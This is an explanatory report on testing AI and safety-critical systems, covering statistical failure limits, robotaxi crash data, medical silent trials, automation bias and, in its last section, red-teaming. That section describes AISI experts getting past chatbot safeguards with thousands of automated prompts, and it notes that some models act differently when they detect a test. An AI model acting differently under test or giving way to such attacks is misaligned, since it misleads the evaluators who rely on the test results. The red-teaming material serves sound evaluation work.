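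It is harder to make test conditions representative of real use. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes an automated fleet's expansion in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where the baseline crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved into denser areas, and the baseline for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the county rate. Its early miles were easier than the miles it would drive later. Old ambulance transcripts could mislead in a similar way if call handlers ask fewer questions once a program suggests the rank, which is one reason to test the program with the staff who will use it. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

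The last assumption fails whenever the developer changes the program. Suppose the program fails on call 2,400 and the developer fixes the fault. The 2,399 successes came from the old version, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase unreliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. The cautious course is to restart the test with new calls.

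Each time a developer starts again with a new version, the chance that at least one version will pass by luck rises. If a developer tested twenty versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and each on fresh calls, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. A deployer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested before one passed.

### Limits too strict to test

Industrial safety standards often require far lower failure rates than 1 in 1,000. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets a band of dangerous failure rates for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). The rates are per demand for functions needed no more than about once a year, and per hour for those needed more often. The last column applies the 3/*p* rule to the highest hourly rate in each band.

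| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour | Failure-free running needed, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The ambulance program shows how much the unit matters. The service takes 10,000 life-threatening calls a year, so the hourly column applies. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per call allows ten failures a year, or about one every 876 hours, which is more than 100 times too frequent for even SIL 1. Judged per call, the same limit would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

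A developer could demonstrate SIL 1 by running 100 copies for about four months, but could not feasibly demonstrate SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a requirement typical of aircraft control, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

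They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developer would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

A developer can also try to avoid a long test by having separate teams write three versions of the program and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring how rarely very reliable versions fail together takes as long as the original test.

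Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by considering how confident an observer should be after a run without failures. An observer with no other evidence should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same confidence over a billion hours, the observer must watch the system run for a billion hours without failure, or start with strong evidence from elsewhere. They considered a developer's record, mathematical proofs and similar older products, and found that combining such evidence helped, but not enough to make up for the missing test hours.

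The argument is weaker for slow systems that testers can run quickly, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. A ranking program takes one input per call, and a computer could replay four months of transcripts in days. Testing is limited instead by the number of real emergencies with a reliable correct rank. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 is practical, but 1 in a million would take about 3 million life-threatening calls, or 300 years of the service's traffic. For a limit that strict, most of the assurance would have to come from parts simple enough to check directly, such as the rule that sends every "not breathing" call to the top of the queue.

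### Driving standards and the mileage problem

Four standards cover different parts of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and grades each hazard by how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it. ISO 21448 covers harm without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI, including on training data. UL 4600 calls for a safety case from the developer of an automated vehicle and lists subjects the case should address. None sets a maximum crash rate for driverless cars, so developers and researchers usually compare the cars with human drivers.

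Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the formula used for the ambulance calls, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Allowing one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way.

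Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety in terms of deaths by test-driving before release. For injuries, a few million miles could be enough if the cars performed perfectly, because injuries are more common than deaths, with about 77 reported per 100 million miles of human driving. Data from driverless fleets now make it possible to check both conclusions.

### What driverless fleets have shown

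Waymo has by far the most evidence, partly because other companies publish little or no mileage. A peer-reviewed comparison by its researchers covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo says that, compared with human benchmarks, its vehicles had 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

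Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, released a more independent comparison in July 2026, as a preprint that had not passed peer review. They compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that police would probably have recorded, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

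The comparison required judgement because, until June 2025, companies had to report even very minor contacts to the federal regulator, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged that only 22% of incidents across all the companies in the data qualified. Waymo handles the same problem by adjusting the human injury rate upwards. Its latest figures, in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, show 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, close to the IIHS figure of 81%. The similar results from different methods are reassuring, though both depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

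Other differences between the fleets are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the study lacked the mileage data to correct for this. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

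*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that partly addresses this objection. The study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Better braking in newer cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

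The evidence is much weaker for individual cities and crash types than for the total. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio to the human rate of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That range is compatible with a large improvement or with a rate more than three times as high. In Atlanta, Waymo reported no crashes causing serious injury, compared with the roughly 1.2 it expected from human drivers. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of the same result.

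The evidence on deaths is still weak, as Kalra and Paddock predicted. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. At the human rate for those areas, about 1.1 fatal crashes would have been expected in 50 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. The 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they were not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell and was struck by another car. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

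Waymo's record also combines years of software versions, so it does not measure the current version alone. And because cars in a fleet share software, one flaw can affect many of them at once. In May 2026, according to the same news report, Waymo paused freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operated. But most of the miles were driven on public roads after release, so they could not have informed the original decision to release the cars.

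### Simulation

Simulation lets a developer gather driving experience before release without endangering anyone. Many simulators replay a fixed list of situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, which shows whether the car copes with each one but not how often it would crash. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that instead generates continuous traffic modelled on real driving. Its developers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. They gave Autoware's planning software perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by errors in cameras and other sensors.

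Adaptive stress testing searches for failures more directly. An algorithm controls the car's surroundings, for example by changing when a pedestrian steps out or how much noise a sensor produces. It earns a reward for causing a crash and loses part of it for using unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find the most plausible ways to make the car fail. A crash caused by a pedestrian stepping out slightly late is more useful to the developer than one that needs five improbable events in a row. Because the algorithm is trained to cause crashes, the share of its runs that end in one is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads.

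A simulator's results depend on how closely it matches reality, so developers have to validate it too. They can recreate recorded drives and check whether the simulated car brakes and steers as the real one did. They can also compare simulated camera images with real ones, and check whether simulated drivers leave realistic gaps and make realistic mistakes. The most direct check is to use the simulator to predict how often something will happen on a real road or test track, then count how often it does. Developers should make the comparison using drives they did not use to build the simulator.

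*TeraSim* presents its crash estimate as validation of its ability to estimate crash rates, but producing an estimate does not show that it is accurate. A few thousand miles on a closed track with comparable traffic would test this one, because 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles is about one every 240 miles. For a car that kills someone once in 100 million miles, the same check would need hundreds of millions of real miles. Developers can validate the simulator on frequent events such as hard braking and near misses, but they have to assume that it is equally accurate about the rare combinations of events that kill people.

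## Testing with the people and in the places of use

The test on 2,995 past calls measures how often the model fails on finished transcripts, when nobody acts on its ranks. Patients depend on how well the model, callers and handlers work together, which the test doesn't measure. In daily use, callers panic and leave things out, and the line drops words. The callers may also differ from those in the training data. A handler with another call waiting has to decide whether to believe the rank on the screen, and may trust a wrong rank or ignore a right one.

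### Good answers that users don't get

Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured this gap in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), three language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. They chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, who used either one of the models or their usual method, such as a web search. People with a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%.

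In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers adds that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the condition, and no better at deciding where to seek care. The models alone did better than users working with them by about 60 percentage points at identifying conditions, but by only 12 at choosing a course of action. The course of action probably matters more to a patient, and even without users the models chose the wrong one in more than four cases out of ten.

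The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. Users often gave incomplete information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right diagnosis but the user didn't notice or remember it. Two participants described the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model told them to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. A program that ranks emergency calls also depends on the caller's choice of words.

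Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, but The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports on an Oxford study in which real people, unlike simulated ones, often left out relevant facts. The participants worked from invented scenarios, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. Even people with medical training don't necessarily benefit from using a model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

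### Four trials in order

A deployer can look for these problems in stages, exposing more people to the system only after the previous stage has gone well. The table takes an order of stages that is common in medicine and applies it to the ambulance service.

| Trial | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test: the program ranks the service's own past calls | The failure rate for local callers | Whether live data arrive complete and on time | The program exceeds its failure limit |
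| Silent trial: the program ranks live calls, but nobody sees the ranks | Accuracy on current calls, missing data, delays | Whether seeing a rank changes what handlers do | Accuracy falls well below the retrospective result, or ranks arrive after dispatch |
| Supervised pilot: a few handlers use the ranks while a clinician checks every call | How handlers read, override and work around the program | Whether patients do better than before | The clinician has to step in more often than an agreed limit |
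| Controlled trial: the service decides at random which shifts use the program | Whether the program improves on current practice | Very rare harms, or results in other services | A planned interim check shows harm |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar sequence for drug selection, with surveillance after release as the final stage. Before each trial begins, the service should write down what would make it stop, because managers who have already paid for a program and announced it will find it easy to explain away a month of poor results.

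### Local data and the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a severe and often fatal response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of a model on data from outside the organisation that built it. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

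*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), despite raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Much of the discrepancy came from how Epic had defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when clinicians intervened. A model could therefore do well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally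 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled several studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures, and it beat the first version at every site.

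The best alert threshold still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, the University of Michigan had to set it at 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with thresholds set for each hospital, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

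The live alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis, so a false alarm could sometimes be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently, which is easiest before anyone relies on a system, but the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care.

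### Silent trials and pilots

*The silent trial* shows that a model can do well on retrospective data and still fail on live patients. The AUC of a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. No doctor had acted on the bad predictions in the meantime.

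Many silent trials are less informative than this one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC and similar scores, while far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. The ambulance service should therefore compare the silent ranks with hospital records, because a comparison with the handlers' ranks would count any shared mistake as a success. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials in healthcare. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like hospitals to be required to run them before adopting AI tools.

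Some problems appear only when people start using the system. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions and shows red, yellow or green alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an induction period in which clinicians got used to the tool and the team adjusted its thresholds so that clinicians would not tire of alerts. By watching clinicians at work, the team discovered a problem that earlier testing had missed: slow clinic computers were delaying the advice. Penda later ran the tool for a comparison group of clinicians but hid the alerts, so it knew which ones they would have received.

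### A controlled trial that went well

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

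The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The upper end of the interval is 18% higher, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls the difference a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

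Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing women who had no cancer. The first result looks a little less impressive in the raw counts, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, and later screening rounds should help show how many mattered.

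Even so, the trial is a success. An interim analysis found that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the final results show no sign that this led to more missed cancers. The evidence is limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and to an arrangement in which at least one radiologist still read every image.

### Testing the human overseer

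The ambulance service can rely on the handler to correct a wrong rank only if the handler notices the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer.

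Experts can also give way to bad AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across an important 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good. The 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, but this understates how often experts gave way to bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

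*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a reader study in which 12 of 40 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

People can also rely on a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A handler who distrusts the program could therefore override its correct ranks, so a test of oversight has to count both kinds of mistake.

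The ambulance service can test its handlers by planting known errors. Suppose again that the model ranks 1 in 100 life-threatening calls too low and that the failure limit for the whole system is 1 in 1,000. The handlers then have to correct at least nine in ten of the model's errors. The test could run like this:

1. The service collects calls that the model really misranked in the retrospective and silent trials. Invented errors may be too easy to spot.
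2. It replays them in a simulator, so that no real patient is at risk, using the normal screens and a normal workload.
3. It mixes them with many correctly ranked calls. If a third of the ranks are wrong, handlers will become more suspicious than they would be at work.
4. It gives the same calls without ranks to a second group of handlers. If the first group misses more of the planted emergencies, the wrong ranks are misleading them.
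5. It counts the planted errors that handlers correct, and the correct ranks that they change for the worse.

By the earlier formula, handlers would have to correct all of 29 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least nine in ten. The errors should be spread over many handlers, since one careful person could otherwise correct them all. If handlers catch too few, the service could make corrections quicker, or ask handlers for their own rank before showing the model's. The service would have to test that change as well, because the pathology experts sometimes deferred to the AI even after making their own estimates.

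### Slow trials and changing systems

The main objection to such testing is that developers update their systems faster than anyone can finish a trial. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of the AI system, and researchers have since tested version 2.1 on stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, says that such trials often evaluate "moving targets". An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point about the Oxford study in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently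 wrong, study shows*, saying that the company had phased out the model in question and that its current models answer health questions much better.

The objection is fair for large trials with years of follow-up, but local checks can be quick. Emory's part of the Epic study took two months and included 54,420 encounters. A hospital with a similar number of encounters could repeat such a check for most major updates.

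Better models also may not solve problems that come from users. The Oxford researcher writing in Business Standard points to studies suggesting that the same difficulties remain with newer models. OpenAI cited internal data on how often its models make mistakes, but that data doesn't measure whether people describe their symptoms fully or understand the reply. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, but finding out whether that helps would take another test with people.

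*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) presents BRIDGE, a design meant to make repeat trials cheaper by reusing results from an earlier trial for patients about whom the old and new models agree. If a new ranking program agreed with the old one on 95% of calls, the service could focus its new trial on the other 5%. The old results are valid only if patients would have received comparable care in the new trial, so the service might lose the saving if it had also redesigned the handlers' screens.

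A trial can also allow updates under agreed rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends first running high-risk features silently alongside existing work. For features that directly influence what users do, it recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. The ambulance service could run each new version silently while handlers kept using the old one, then repeat the planted-error test. The service would need a new controlled trial only if the update changed many ranks or what handlers see.

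## Red-teaming: planning, running and reporting adversarial tests

A red team looks for new mistakes, whereas the planted-error test relies on ones the service already knows its program makes. The ambulance service might ask paramedics, interpreters and former callers to spend a week trying to make the program rank an emergency as non-urgent, while security testers try to tamper with the queue. Before they start, the service has to decide what they are looking for and leave time to fix what they find.

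### A loosely used term

The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for people who played the part of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming includes. Organisations differed in whether they ran one round or several, and in whether they looked for specific national security risks or anything "harmful". Some work that companies called red-teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do.

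A US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should be on the team or what should happen to the findings. A buyer who hears that a developer has red-teamed its system therefore knows very little about the testing until the developer describes it.

### Deciding what to look for

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and with what result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the one Microsoft's red team uses. That model covers the system, the person who causes the failure, their methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. The paper advises starting from the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts from a favourite method may find flaws with no real consequences.

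The person who causes the failure need not be malicious. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a problem by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when such a user triggers it. An ambulance service certainly has more frightened callers than saboteurs. Its threat model might look like this:

| Who causes the failure | Possible harm | Who could search for it |
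|---|---|---|
| A caller who is confused or needs an interpreter | An emergency waits in the non-urgent queue | Paramedics, interpreters, former callers |
| A handler working in a hurry | The program ranks a call without a vital detail | Handlers from another service |
| A caller who exaggerates to get help sooner | A minor injury delays a real emergency | Experienced dispatchers |
| An intruder in the computer network | Ranks change, or the queue stops | Security testers |

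Instructions to the team can be too broad or too narrow. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with little time and a vague brief who kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. But a team with a narrow brief can't find a harm the planners never thought of. The service could give each row of the table its own share of the week and leave the last day unassigned.

The planners also have to specify which version of the system and its safeguards to test. That version should include the software around the model. In one of Microsoft's exercises, the team found that a video-processing application contained an outdated component, unrelated to the model, through which an attacker might have reached internal systems.

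Red-teamers can test a system with its safeguards on, to see how well it resists attacks, or with them off, to see what someone could do after getting past them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, often switches some safeguards off for the second kind of test. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other, so testers need to report the results separately.

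### The team, its access and its time

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, large groups recruited online or at public events, and language models used to test other models. In two of the six exercises, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, which favours flaws that are quick to find. But crowds are more varied than expert teams, and language models can make far more attempts than either.

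Experts are hardest to replace when someone has to judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can recognise hate speech well enough, but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity. It also matters how experienced the experts are. For the Chinese medical model in *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks, but 90% of them were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and nearly half were in their first or second year.

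People whom the system could harm know things that experts don't. A Portuguese-speaking caller, for example, knows how an elderly relative would describe chest pain. Feffer and colleagues think involving such people directly is difficult but possible. The service should pay them and let them stop if they find the material distressing. Microsoft's team is also concerned about distress among testers who read disturbing output all day.

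Feffer and colleagues suspect that a developer's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants it to go ahead. Outsiders are freer to recommend that but usually can't enforce it. A team of staff and outsiders helps only if a named manager has to respond to its findings in writing.

### Searching by hand and by machine

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. The chatbot refused their own requests, but it eventually complied when they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts.

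People are better than programs at noticing a new kind of failure, but worse at varying and repeating it. Repetition matters because many models give different answers to the same input. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times. The team has built a tool, PyRIT, that automates much of this work, but it still relies on people to set priorities and recognise unfamiliar harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

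The ambulance service can therefore start by having paramedics test the program by telephone. If they discover that it misreads callers who describe an emergency calmly, a computer can generate 500 variations of such a call with different ages, symptoms and line quality. A clinician then has to check that each variation still describes an emergency.

### Scoring, repair and retest

The team should agree on a severity scale before it finds anything, just as the service sets its stopping rules before a trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for scoring attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. An ambulance service needs a different scale, which could score how badly a failure would harm the patient, how ordinary the call is,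 and how likely the handler is to notice the failure. Missing a cardiac arrest whenever the caller whispers would then rank far above a failure that requires bizarre wording.

Developers often repair a model by training it on its failures. The *SafeMed-R1* developers wrote about 10,000 adversarial medical queries and used them to make their model more cautious. Such training can make a model too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite models that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke, and an over-cautious ranking program would fill the queue with false emergencies. They also note that developers rarely mention other remedies, such as monitoring inputs and outputs or not deploying the model in some settings. The owners of Microsoft's video application fixed it without any training, by updating the faulty component and cutting it off from the network.

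A retest should include the cases that originally failed and new cases of the same kind, since the model may have learned to handle only the reported wording. The service should also repeat its ordinary accuracy test in case the repair has broken something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of breaking and fixing for this reason.

The retest has to cover the version people will use. AISI needed six hours to find a general way past the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the safeguards worked in the final version.

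### Why the findings give no failure rate

AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.4%, but a user's chance of getting a harmful answer may be different because the testers were trying to cause failures. The percentage would also rise with a more skilled team and fall with a million careless extra attempts, even if the models stayed the same.

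The service can still find out how much a flaw matters by going back to a random sample. Suppose its red team shows that the program misranks half of the calls in which someone describes an overdose as sleep. The service then reads a random sample of past life-threatening calls and finds that 1 in 500 is of this kind. That amounts to 20 calls a year, of which the program would misrank 10. If handlers corrected none of them, this flaw alone would reach the limit of 1 in 1,000.

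A fixed set of requests does give a rate, but only for that set. The campaign group Tech against Terrorism put the same 627 requests to 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the share of usable answers ranged from just under 2% to 16.9%, depending on the user's claimed purpose. The set allows a fair comparison of models, but it can't be used to estimate how often real users get dangerous help, because nobody knows how closely the requests match real ones.

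The same caution applies to an exercise led by doctors. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four chatbots. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, meaning worse than a qualified specialist would write, and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. They considered about 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, meaning that they could harm a patient who followed them, and 13% of those from Llama and GPT-4o.

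Draelos and colleagues call this red-teaming, but it is closer to a test, since the questions came from common internet searches and nobody wrote them to make a chatbot fail. The percentages are still not failure rates in everyday use, because the study left out requests for general medical knowledge, which are less risky, and counted each question once no matter how often people ask it. Only one physician rated the answers to each question. A strict physician would have raised all four chatbots' rates, so the comparison between chatbots is probably more reliable than the rates. All four chatbots date from 2024.

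The study's main strength is that the physicians could object to anything dangerous. By contrast, Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, penalises only the unsafe statements that clinicians have listed in advance for each question. There are far more ways to give bad medical advice than anyone could list.

### What two teams can show

Two independent teams can estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the ranking program and another finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the first team's 20 flaws. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 flaws are about half of the total:

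20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If both teams had found the same 8 flaws, it would be about 10 undiscovered flaws, and if they had found the same 12, it would be about 2. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, such as whether misreading "asleep" and misreading "resting" are one problem or two.

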